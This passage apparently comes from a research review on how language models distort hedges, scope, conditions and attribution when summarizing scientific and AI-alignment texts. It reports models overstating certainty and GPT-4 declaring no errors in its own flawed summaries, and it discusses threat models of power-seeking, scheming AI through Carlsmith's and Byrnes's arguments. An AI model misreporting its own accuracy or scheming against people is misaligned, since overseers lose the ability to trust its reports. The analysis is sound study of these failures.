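Most research papers do not resemble these documents. On subjects where models had no firm view, such as political questions or open scientific ones, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time, and faithfulness barely varied with the type of claim. The risk is therefore probably greatest for papers that challenge an established finding or study harmful beliefs. Harlow's statement that older pills cause falls would be at fairly low risk, since it agrees with what a model's training data is likely to contain about sleeping pills.

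### Summaries that withhold the author's position

A model can avoid all four errors by being vague. "Harlow discusses the benefits and drawbacks of replacing older sleeping pills with veltamine" is true and attributes nothing to the wrong person, but a reader cannot tell whether Harlow favors the change. "Harlow argues that veltamine should replace older sleeping pills, which cause falls" gives the position and a reason in one fewer word.

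Counting only false attributions favors summaries that are vague about the author's position. Suppose one model states the author's position in all of 100 summaries and gets 5 wrong, while another states it in only 40 of the 100 and gets 1 wrong. The second model has an error rate of 1% instead of 5%, but it correctly states the author's position in 39 summaries instead of 95. In a fair test, evaluators would therefore also ask readers what the author concluded and count "cannot tell" as a failure whenever the source gives a clear answer.

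It is unclear how often models report quoted objections as the author's view. In interviews for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), philosophers described models as neutral and detached, and some complained that models "skirt by" questions and produce abstract, imprecise statements. They also pointed out that wording changes that seem trivial to outsiders can matter to philosophers. They were describing conversations with earlier models, which might behave differently when summarizing a text whose author has a definite view.

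"Discusses" is sometimes the right word in a summary, because an author may survey a debate without taking a side or write a dialogue in which no speaker clearly wins. Naming a winner then attributes to the author a position they never took.

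## Why models make these errors

Most proposed causes concern errors of scope and certainty rather than lost conditions or misattribution. Several could affect the same rewrite, but they lead to different predictions, and some have better evidence than others.

### Training that rewards decisive answers

A chatbot starts as a base model, which learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Its developer then fine-tunes it on example answers and usually adds preference training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject hedged answers, the chatbot may learn to avoid hedges and then drop them from summaries too.

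This explanation predicts a bias against hedges in people's choices, in the reward model's scores and in the finished chatbot. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found all three in models tested in 2023. In four preference datasets, one of which covered summaries, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters penalized doubt but did not reward emphasis. A reward model trained on these datasets scored the openings of answers about capital cities, giving plain statements an average of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The base and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF version used fewer.

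A plain statement can sound confident without any emphasis. In another experiment from the study, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. The raters' bias therefore better explains why a model would delete "may" than why Gemini changed "we show that" to "our analysis proves that".

The gap between 5.02% and 4.47% is small, and some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse in other ways. But training can amplify a small preference. In an idealized version of RLHF, the developer maximizes the reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for departing from the earlier model $\pi_0$. The best solution gives each answer $y$ a probability

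$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is its reward. Suppose that raters prefer a plain answer to an otherwise identical hedged one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way of turning such choices into rewards, the plain answer's reward is higher by $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.2$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of hedging fall by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that used to hedge half the time would then hedge about 12% of the time. The 55% and the value of $\beta$ are invented, but they show that a slight bias among raters does not have to remain slight.

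Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model that Zhou's team had used and four newer ones. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

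Both studies mostly concern question answering, where a hedge expresses the model's own doubt. In a summary, the hedge comes from the source, and a rater who has read the source might prefer the version that keeps it. Belem and colleagues therefore treat preference training as one possible but unestablished cause of certainty distortion. They also found that GPT-5.4 made news rewrites less certain twice as often as it made them more certain, which fits poorly with the idea that preference training makes models sound more certain.

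One study of essay writing fits poorly with the idea that models generally prefer decisive claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among participants who relied heavily on the model than among those without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. Neutrality also differs from hedging, since an essay can flatly assert that both sides are right.

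### Helpfulness and newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee suggested two possible explanations, which they did not test, for the higher rates of overgeneralization they found in newer models. The first is that developers tune larger models to be helpful, and raters may favor confident, widely applicable answers over precise but complicated ones. The second is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training disrupts a skill the model had already learned.

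They saw some support in ChatGPT-4.5, which generalized less than several other new models. It was available only as a research preview, and they reasoned that a model still in development should have less of the problem. But "research preview" describes how OpenAI released the model, not how much preference training it had received. Two finished models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also produced slightly fewer generalized summaries of medical abstracts.

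The 2026 data do not show that more capable models exaggerate more. In Belem and colleagues' news task, the larger Claude and GPT models inflated fewer sentences than the smallest model in each family, and the two Gemini models inflated about the same number. This is only indirect evidence against Peters and Chin-Yee's suggestion, because a model's size does not indicate its age or how its developer tuned it. The evidence is also indirect because Belem and colleagues measured certainty rather than scope, and results for the two can differ. Claude models stayed closest to their sources in the 2025 study of scope, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest rates of certainty distortion in 2026. A single tendency to please users would not easily explain both results.

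### Imitation of science news

Models learn from human writing, including science journalism that removes hedges to make findings more striking. A model asked to write like a journalist may copy this habit along with the style. If so, it should distort certainty more when writing news than when paraphrasing, and the difference should be greatest for models that adopt the style most fully.

Both predictions hold in Belem and colleagues' data. All five models in the main experiment changed certainty more often in news rewrites. The increase was about 27 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which often began sentences with "Researchers have" or "Scientists have" and used verbs such as "discovered". It was about 7 points for GPT-5.4 nano, which mostly kept phrases such as "we find". News rewriting was still associated with inflation after the researchers adjusted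 for length, similarity in meaning and differences between models.

But the models' news rewrites changed certainty more often than published news sentences did. If that rough comparison holds, the models were not simply matching the average journalist, though they may have imitated an exaggerated idea of science news. The news genre also cannot explain why models changed certainty when asked only to paraphrase.

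A new genre does not always increase distortion. Four of the five models changed fewer sentences from X-ray reports when they simplified them for patients than when they paraphrased them. Belem and colleagues note that radiologists have standard conventions for expressing degrees of uncertainty, which models may have learned.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models might learn to overgeneralize from human texts, just as they can acquire gender and political biases from them. This is plausible given how common generics are in psychology papers. It fits medicine less well, because most of the medical abstracts in the study reported their results in the past tense. A model that imitated those abstracts would have kept the past tense, so the tendency would have to come from other writing, such as textbooks or health websites.

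### Familiar phrasing in place of the source's

A model might also replace unusual wording with wording it has often seen. If its training data contained "exercise improves sleep" far more often than "exercise may improve sleep in some older adults", its paraphrase of the longer claim could end up closer to the shorter one. Unlike imitation of news, this could happen without a request for a new style.

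Belem and colleagues proposed that distortion rates were lower in X-ray sentences because a model has no familiar wording for a particular patient's lungs. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the two fields also differed in their conventions and prompts.

Belem and colleagues also found more distortion, mostly inflation, when models always chose the most probable next word. Random word choice therefore cannot be the main cause of that distortion, and the result fits the idea that the most familiar wording is often the more certain one. For scope, however, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalized conclusions when word choice was least random.

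Models can move a text far from its author's wording when they revise it, as Abdulhai and colleagues showed using essays about self-driving cars. 86 students had written and revised the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku the first drafts and the same expert feedback the students had received. They compared the drafts using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The students' revisions made small changes in many directions, while the models' made larger changes in a common direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections.

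One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku made the conclusion more certain by removing "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

The essays shifted in a shared direction, as one would expect if models replaced each student's wording with similar stock phrases. But the revised essays ended up in a region of the embedding space that contained none of the students' essays, so the models did not just make them more like a typical student essay. The models may have been following a style acquired in later training. Abdulhai and colleagues speculate that RLHF rewards text that most people find convincing, which could explain why the revisions used both more emotional and more analytical language.

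Models may also use words for certainty imprecisely. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine models describe simulated predictions with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A model lost points when its choices contradicted one another, for example by calling a 65% chance "unlikely" and a 45% chance "likely". The models first had to infer each probability from 100 samples. Giving them the exact figures did not solve the problem, so the researchers concluded that it lay in turning numbers into words. Similar imprecision could lead a model to replace "suggest" with "indicate" as if they were equally strong. But imprecision alone would not explain why most models overstate certainty more often than they understate it.

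### Pressure to be brief

A summary can often drop hedges and conditions to save words and still be grammatical. If brevity were the whole explanation, overstatement should increase as summaries get shorter and disappear when a summary is as long as its source.

Only the first prediction holds, because several models still inflated the claims in about half of the news rewrites that stayed within one word of the source's length. This test is not quite decisive, since a model can change "may help" to "helps" and stay within that limit, or drop a longer hedge and use the space for something else. Even so, a model that keeps the length almost unchanged has little need to cut anything.

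Belem and colleagues did not measure lost conditions, and brevity is probably a better explanation for those. LLaMA 3.3's 18-word sentence about dulaglutide was too short to include all the trial's conditions, though brevity cannot explain why the model added the word "safe".

### Belief in the claim

A model might strengthen claims that agree with what it learned in training and weaken those that don't. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking models about each scientific finding and combining the answers into a score for how strongly they supported or opposed the finding. They then compared these scores with how certainty changed when the models rewrote the findings.

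The correlation, again measured by Kendall's tau, was about −0.1. This statistic compares findings two at a time. If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in which the finding with more support from the model also gained more certainty, and $D$ is the number in which it gained less. A value of −0.1 would mean that 45% of pairs fit the prediction and 55% went the other way. The test therefore gives the idea no support.

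The connection between a model's beliefs and its wording is plausibly weak. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can teach a model to add suitable hedges without changing its answers.

Belief does not appear to explain the inflation for ordinary research papers, but it may still matter for claims that a model firmly rejects. The models that Zahraei and colleagues tested often weakened such claims. Belem and colleagues might have missed this effect because they used published findings, few of which a model would have strong reason to reject.

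### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The most useful experiment would be to give the same rewriting task to several versions of one model: the base model, the version fine-tuned on example answers, and the version with preference training. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for question answering. If only the last version overstated certainty, preference training would be the likely cause. If the base model already overstated it as much, the cause would have to be its original training or the task. Base models often fail to follow instructions, so every version would need the same few examples of faithful rewrites in its prompt.

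Changing one feature of the task at a time would help to separate the other causes:

| Proposed cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of genre | The requested style, from science news to a cautious medical journal | Certainty rises in news and stays the same or falls in the journal style |
| Familiar phrasing | Well-known claims and similar claims about invented drugs | Models inflate the well-known claims more |
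| Brevity | The word limit, from half to twice the source's length | Inflation shrinks as the limit rises |
| Belief | Claims that the model accepts and rejects, all equally familiar | Models strengthen only the claims that they accept |

Familiar phrasing and belief are hard to separate as causes because models tend to believe the claims they have seen most often. Popular myths can help separate them. Many people have written that sugar makes children hyperactive, but a model may also have learned that controlled trials do not support the claim. When it rewrites a sentence saying that sugar "may" have this effect, we would expect it to strengthen the claim if familiar phrasing is the cause and weaken it if belief is.

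Comparing versions of a model would still not show which part of preference training was responsible, since the training also affects length, tone and format. Fein and colleagues' method offers a way to isolate the penalty for hedging. They averaged a reward model's internal representations of hedged answers and of direct answers, and used the difference between the averages to define a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from each representation $h$:

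$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

The correction significantly reduced the bias against hedges in all five reward models. Researchers could train two copies of the same chatbot, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version, and have both rewrite the same findings. If the second copy overstated their certainty less, the penalty for hedging would be at least part of the cause.

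## Error rates on long alignment arguments

No published study appears to have measured how often language models overgeneralize or drop caveats when they summarize essays about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Much of the debate about alignment takes place on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. People have posted model-written summaries on both since 2023, but nobody seems to have checked a sample of them claim by claim.

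Error rates for summaries of scientific texts are a poor substitute for rates measured on long alignment arguments. A typical abstract has fewer than 200 words and mostly reports the authors' own findings, whereas an alignment essay may run to thousands of words and spend many of them on views the author rejects. These differences probably make lost conditions and misattribution more common in summaries of essays. But essays often repeat their main claims, which gives a model several chances to get them right.

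### A chain of conditional probabilities

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* shows how much can depend on a condition. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, people would permanently lose power to AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

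| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
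| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column multiplies the probabilities together:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051.$$

Suppose that a model wrote, "Carlsmith estimates a 65% chance that AI systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage." The number, the event and the author are all correct. But the 65% applies only if the first three premises hold, and Carlsmith thought there was only a 21% chance of that. His figures put the chance of all four premises at about 14%, so the summary overstates it almost fivefold. (The chance of the damage alone could be somewhat higher than 14%, since it might happen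 even if the third premise were false.)

Quoting a premise's probability without its conditions causes a larger error for later premises. Someone who quoted the sixth figure alone as "a 95% chance of existential catastrophe" would overstate Carlsmith's overall estimate more than eighteenfold. Checking that the number appears in the source would not catch such mistakes, and it might not show which premise the number came from, because 65% and 40% each appear twice.

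Most alignment essays state their conditions in words, so nobody can calculate how much a summary distorts by leaving them out, but the distortion can be just as large. For example, an author might write that a safety plan "would probably work" under three assumptions. If the author gives each assumption an independent 70% chance, and "probably" also means 70%, the chance that the assumptions hold and the plan works is $0.7^4$, or about 24%. A summary that leaves out the assumptions makes this doubtful author sound optimistic.

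In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5%, but in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. It is still accurate to say that he estimated 5% in 2021, but "Carlsmith estimates the risk at about 5%" wrongly presents that figure as his current view, much as the present tense turns one trial's result into a general claim about a drug.

### Caricatures and opening disclaimers

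A June 2026 post by alignment researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates the problem of attribution. It is about whether superintelligent AI would be "egregiously misaligned", meaning that it would scheme against people and ruthlessly pursue its own ends. Byrnes writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect this outcome unless someone invents a breakthrough alignment technique. He places almost everyone who works on or studies large language models on the other side of the debate.

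Byrnes describes each side's position under a heading that labels it "caricatured". He then gives two criticisms of each side, a "true objection" and a "within-frame complaint". The second term suggests a criticism that accepts the other side's framework for the sake of argument. The post therefore contains two caricatures, four criticisms and Byrnes's own view, which agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on an important point. A summary could confuse them in several ways:

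| Possible summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "Yudkowsky and Soares write that...", followed by a sentence from the first caricature | The sentence is Byrnes's deliberately simplified version of their view. |
| "Byrnes argues that...", followed by the same sentence | Byrnes is describing a position that he goes on to criticize. |
| "Byrnes rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion." | He writes that careful thought about superintelligence gives good reasons to expect egregious misalignment without a breakthrough. |
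| "Byrnes expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless." | This leaves out the condition that nobody has made a breakthrough. |
| "People who work on language models are not worried about scheming AI." | Byrnes writes that some of them are very concerned about it. |
| "Byrnes's main objection is...", followed by a within-frame complaint | He lists his "true objection" separately. |

Of the second and third summaries, one overstates how much Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, and the other understates it. Whether he agrees with them overall has no clear right answer, so a fair test has to use questions about individual claims.

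The length of each part of Byrnes's post could also mislead a model. In the audio version, the two caricatures last 2 minutes and 11 seconds, while the conclusion lasts about 10 seconds. A summary with the same proportions would consist largely of views that Byrnes had labeled as distorted.

A single disclaimer can also apply to a whole essay. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* warns at the start that everything in it is uncertain but that, for readability, its points appear "in their strongest form, without hedges and caveats". The first point is that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". A model could copy that sentence exactly and, without the disclaimer, still make the author sound more certain than the post does. Belem and colleagues' single-sentence comparison would find no change, because the disclaimer is in a different paragraph.

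Many LessWrong posts open with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident the author is or how much work went into the post. If software splits a long post into parts and summarizes each separately, only the first part will contain this note.

### Trials on the forums

In April 2023, an account called gpt4_summaries began posting GPT-4 summaries under LessWrong posts, many of them about alignment. It asked readers to vote separately on whether each summary was useful or harmful and whether it was correct or wrong. No tally of the votes appears to have been published. Even a full tally would not give an error rate, because each vote covered a whole summary, and some voters may not have read the post.

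Replies to the gpt4_summaries account were mixed. Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of models, called the summary of his post on Othello-GPT "surprisingly decent" and said the weaknesses it listed were things he had not tried to cover. Another reader did not find a summary of a long news roundup useful or accurate. The operator said the software had made a summary of summaries because the post was too long for the model, and agreed that the result was probably especially bad.

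One satirical post argued that good vibes would solve alignment. GPT-4 recognized the satire in the first sentence of its summary but later wrote that "the author proposes fostering a sense of symbiosis and interconnectedness through good vibes", and listed a lack of scientific backing among the post's weaknesses. In reply, someone who appears to be the post's author asked for a summary of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, a satire that recommends eating poor children, with "the same general methodology and level of contextual awareness". The template may have contributed, since it required a list of arguments, strengths and weaknesses for every post.

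Certainty could also change within a single summary. One post defended deep learning as possibly the most interpretable route to general intelligence. GPT-4's opening reported the author's view that looking for more interpretable alternatives "could be misguided", but its list of takeaways stated flatly that "we should not be seeking" them. Elsewhere, the takeaways were more cautious, saying that what makes these models hard to interpret "may stem from" their training material, while the list of arguments said that it "comes from" that material. An author can make the same point with different levels of confidence, so these mismatches do not prove an error, but a reader's impression could depend on which line of the summary they read.

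The template also had an entry for GPT-4 to report factual mistakes in its own summaries. GPT-4 completed this entry in eight summaries and reported no errors. For one of the eight, the roundup summary that the reader had found neither useful nor accurate, it wrote "N/A".

Later in 2023, two forum users tried to replace a weekly digest that Zoe Williams had written by hand. *GPT-powered EA/LW weekly summary* describes how one of them, Hamish, wrote scripts that collected the previous week's posts with more than 50 karma (the forums' measure of votes) and had GPT-4 summarize them. The two users thought the results were "good enough to be useful". They noticed no fabrications after minimal checking, but warned that the summaries often dropped valuable details or got the emphasis wrong.

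The makers shortened overlong posts by cutting text from the middle. This is particularly risky for arguments. If an author states an objection near the beginning and answers it in the middle, the model receives the objection without the answer. If the conclusion comes at the end, the model may receive it without the assumptions it depends on.

The corrections that readers posted on the EA Forum mostly concerned bylines. The scripts that collected the posts got some usernames wrong and listed only one author for posts that had several, so these errors did not come from GPT-4's reading of the arguments. In at least two cases, GPT-4 correctly distinguished a post's author from the person whose ideas the post reported. It credited claims about the limits of alignment to Stephen Wolfram, whose interview one post discussed, and an analysis of loosely defined concepts to Javier Gomez-Lavin, whose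 talk another post described.

EA Forum staff also posted automatic summaries through an account called SummaryBot and invited readers to point out mistakes. One summary covered a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about whether larger language models would lead to artificial general intelligence. It attributed each argument to the correct side and reported the author's own estimate, a 70% chance by 2040, separately. The labels may have made these arguments easier to attribute than an objection that an author voices without a label.

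SummaryBot also summarized a post that accused a writer of misconduct. It began by writing that the post "presents evidence" for the accusations, but then listed them in bullets as facts. Anyone who copied a single bullet would repeat an allegation without saying who made it. Forum summaries often put one framing sentence above a list, and the list is the easiest part to quote.

Readers chose which of these summaries to comment on, so the examples cannot show how common any error was. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and newer models can read most posts in full.

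### A toy test of research summaries

Mistakes in summaries could matter more if people come to rely on summaries to supervise AI research. If AI agents produced thousands of alignment results, a person might have to judge from a summary whether the next system was safe. In July 2026, a group of researchers tested a simple version of this situation. They replaced the results with 48 invented languages and the person with a weak language model.

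Three Claude models each received 100 example translations from a language and wrote a short summary of its grammar. A much weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then used the summary to translate new phrases. Gemma translated 43% of the phrases correctly with the best summaries, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in at most 150 tokens, and 40% with all 100 examples instead. The difference was within the margin of error.

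A model could understand the material and still summarize it poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 93% right when it translated the phrases itself, close to Opus's 99%, but its best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples would.

The researchers also changed the word order in some examples so that the evidence conflicted. Opus often declined to state a rule about word order in these cases. Sonnet kept stating one even when half the examples were wrong. Stating a rule despite conflicting evidence resembles presenting a disputed finding as settled in a summary, but here the researchers knew the correct rule and could control how much evidence contradicted it.

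The experiment provides less evidence about lost conditions, because it scored summaries by how well Gemma translated. If a grammatical exception affects 2% of phrases, leaving it out can lower the score by at most two percentage points. But an argument's whole conclusion may depend on a condition that appears once, as it does on the first premise in Carlsmith's report. The experiment also could not test misattribution, because the invented languages had no authors who hedged or quoted their opponents.

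### Conversational hedges in video transcripts

Alignment authors often hedge informally, with phrases such as "my guess is", "I feel like" or "kind of". The closest evidence on how summarizing affects such phrases comes from spoken Japanese. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, studied transcripts of 74 long medical videos on YouTube. They had a small model, Qwen2 7B, summarize each transcript, then compared how often hedges appeared in the transcripts and in the summaries.

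They counted two kinds of hedge. Conversational hedges were Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "kind of", "I feel that", "might", "I wonder" and "seems like". Formal hedges included "probably", "it is considered that" and "not necessarily". In the summaries, conversational hedges became significantly rarer as a share of all words and formal ones became significantly more common. The increase was smaller than the decrease, so hedges became rarer overall.

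In a separate word count based on a standard psychological dictionary, both tentative words and words expressing certainty were rarer in the summaries. Wake and colleagues concluded that the model had turned hesitant speech into something closer to polished explanation.

Shortening the transcripts with software that retrieved relevant passages also reduced conversational hedges, but did not significantly change formal ones. When a model instead selected medical sentences and kept their original wording, neither kind of hedge changed significantly. However, in eight videos that one of the researchers checked by hand, the model found only 192 of 845 relevant sentences, or about 23%.

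The researchers also tested whether another model could identify misleading videos. It caught 63 of the 64 misleading videos when given the full transcripts, but only 32 when given the summaries. Lost hedges may not be the reason, since the summaries also contained less emotional language and more institutional and technical terms. The model also wrongly rejected 6 of the 10 sound videos when it had the transcripts, compared with 2 when it had the summaries. Part of the drop in detection therefore came from a general tendency to accept more videos when given summaries.

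These results do not provide a rate for forum posts, but they suggest that informal hedges there may be at particular risk of being dropped. Speakers use expressions like "kind of" partly as filler, which a summary can drop without changing a claim. Forum writers have time to edit, so their "kind of" is more likely to be deliberate. The study counted words without checking how each was used. Most of the videos were misleading, all were in Japanese, and the model that summarized them was small and old.

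Replacing an informal hedge with a formal one can also lose information, and counting hedges would not detect the loss. If a summary changes "I kind of suspect that this plan fails" to "this plan may fail", it keeps a hedge but no longer shows that the claim is one person's suspicion. "May" could also suggest a lower probability than the author intended.

### Design of a direct study

A direct study could ask the authors of posts to judge how models had summarized them. Authors know which claims they endorse and how confident they were, although they may remember what they meant instead of what they wrote. The study could reduce that problem by having them describe their claims before they see a summary:

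1. Researchers choose 47 posts at random from long alignment essays, without favoring popular ones. The posts should be newer than the models' training data, so that the models cannot rely on other people's discussions of them.
2. Each model summarizes every post in response to a plain request. A person who knows the field writes a summary of the same length for comparison.
3. Researchers draw ten claims at random from each summary and find the matching passages in the post. They record claims with no matching passage as fabrications.
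4. The author reads only the passages and records each claim's scope, certainty, conditions and attribution. A second reader does the same without consulting the author.
5. The author then sees the claims from the summaries, without knowing who or what wrote them, and marks which parts have changed and in which direction.

If the author and the second reader disagree about a claim in the fourth step, the post itself may be unclear. The researchers should report those claims separately instead of counting them all as model errors.

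Drawing claims from the summaries matters because a short summary leaves out most of a long essay. If the researchers drew ten claims from each post instead, only one or two might appear in the summary, and the study would have too few claims to measure how often models distort the ones they keep. Omissions need a separate test, in which the post's author lists the claims and conditions that any fair summary should include.

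Carlsmith's fourth premise shows what an author would record:

| Part | Author's description | Summary with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Capable, planning systems deployed by 2070 | "AI systems of every kind" could do this damage. |
| Certainty | 65% if the conditions hold | The damage is "almost certain" if the conditions hold. |
| Conditions | The first three premises are true. | There is "a 65% chance" of this damage. |
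| Attribution | Carlsmith's own estimate | "Experts estimate" the chance at 65%. |

The number of claims needed depends on how precise the result should be. To measure an error rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

independent claims. For an error rate of 20% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 246.

Claims from the same post are unlikely to be independent. If a model mistakes a satire for a sincere proposal, for example, it may get all ten claims wrong for the same reason. With $k$ claims per post and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

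$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

If $k$ is 10 and $\rho$ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The study then needs about 467 claims, or 470 from 47 posts. Taking more claims from each post reduces the number of posts but increases the total amount of work:

| Claims per post | Posts needed | Total claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 69 | 345 |
| 10 | 47 | 470 |
| 20 | 36 | 720 |

These numbers apply to each model separately. At a correlation of 0.1, the study would need at least 25 posts, however many claims each contained. That correlation is a guess, and a small pilot study should check it. If it were 0.3, the study would need about 91 posts with ten claims each.

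Measuring rare errors requires a larger sample. If models misattributed 5% of claims, a margin of five points would be almost useless, because the result could be anything from zero to 10%. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 870 claims from 87 posts. Researchers could instead draw extra claims from passages where authors describe other people's views, since most misattributions probably occur there, but they would then have to give those claims less weight when calculating an overall rate.

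## Prompts and settings that change the error rate

Users can word their requests differently, and some can also control how randomly the model picks its words. Peters and Chin-Yee tested both changes on summaries of abstracts, and Belem and colleagues tested both on rewrites of single sentences. The two studies reached opposite results about randomness. The instructions they tried ranged from fairly helpful to possibly harmful, depending on the wording and the model.

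### Three ways to ask for a summary

Peters and Chin-Yee asked for a summary of an abstract's main findings in their plain prompt. In the step-by-step prompt, they added "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", because an earlier study had found that this phrase made models more accurate than neutral wording did. In the accuracy prompt, they told models to stay faithful to the source and included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

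Across all models, the step-by-step prompt made no significant difference (p = 0.59). The accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). At that ratio, if 50% of conclusions were generalized without the prompt, about 66% would be with it. The p-value of 0.020 was just below the study's threshold of 0.025.

These averages hide large differences between models. Six models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts with all three prompts. The table gives each model's net rate, which is the percentage of summaries with generalized conclusions minus the 20% of abstracts that already had them:

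| Model | Plain | Step-by-step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

With the accuracy prompt, DeepSeek's net rate rose from 26% to 67%, a larger increase than those for the two GPT models, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA combined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 11% to 4%, although a difference of seven summaries in 100 could be due to chance. The step-by-step prompt raised DeepSeek's rate by 22 points and lowered LLaMA's by 13. A prompt with no average effect can therefore still change a particular model's rate.

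The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. With the plain prompt, the error rates of LLaMA and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 58 points apart. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude or older models for this reason, but newer versions have since replaced the ones they tested.

The accuracy prompt led two older models to broaden more abstracts and narrow fewer. GPT-3.5 Turbo broadened 33 of the 200 abstracts, up from 23, and narrowed 2, down from 9. GPT-4 Turbo broadened 47, up from 41, and narrowed 4, down from 8. About 40% of each model's net increase in broadening therefore came from narrowing fewer abstracts. Neither model turned specific findings into generics more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 31 times with either prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo's count fell from 51 to 47. Most of the change was in tense, with a few more recommendations.

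### Whether forbidding an error can cause it

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have backfired through something like ironic rebound, a psychological effect in which people who try not to think of something think of it more. If so, telling a model to avoid inaccuracies might make them more likely. They note that this idea remains to be tested and warn against treating models too much like people.

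Their experiment cannot show that the ban was responsible, because the accuracy prompt differed from the plain one in several other ways. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) prints the prompts side by side. The accuracy prompt also requested a "comprehensive and information-dense" summary with key points, research questions and conclusions in an easy-to-understand format, while the plain prompt requested only the main findings. Authors often report results in the past tense and draw conclusions in the present, so a request for conclusions could by itself produce more present-tense statements. That would fit the breakdown for the two older models. A fair test would use two prompts that differed only in the ban.

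Romanov and Niederer argue that a model cannot reliably judge its own accuracy, so an instruction to avoid inaccuracies gives it little usable guidance. This could explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why the summaries got worse.

Other bans have not backfired. When Belem and colleagues added "Do not hallucinate" to their prompts, models changed the certainty of fewer sentences. Nguyen and Salim's instruction not to check facts made models much better at reporting users' beliefs.

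*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine openly available models for ironic rebound with single forbidden words. Each prompt introduced a topic and told the model not to mention a certain word. After up to 1,024 tokens of other text, the researchers measured how likely the model was to produce that word. In most of the models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the largest models tested, showed little or no rebound.

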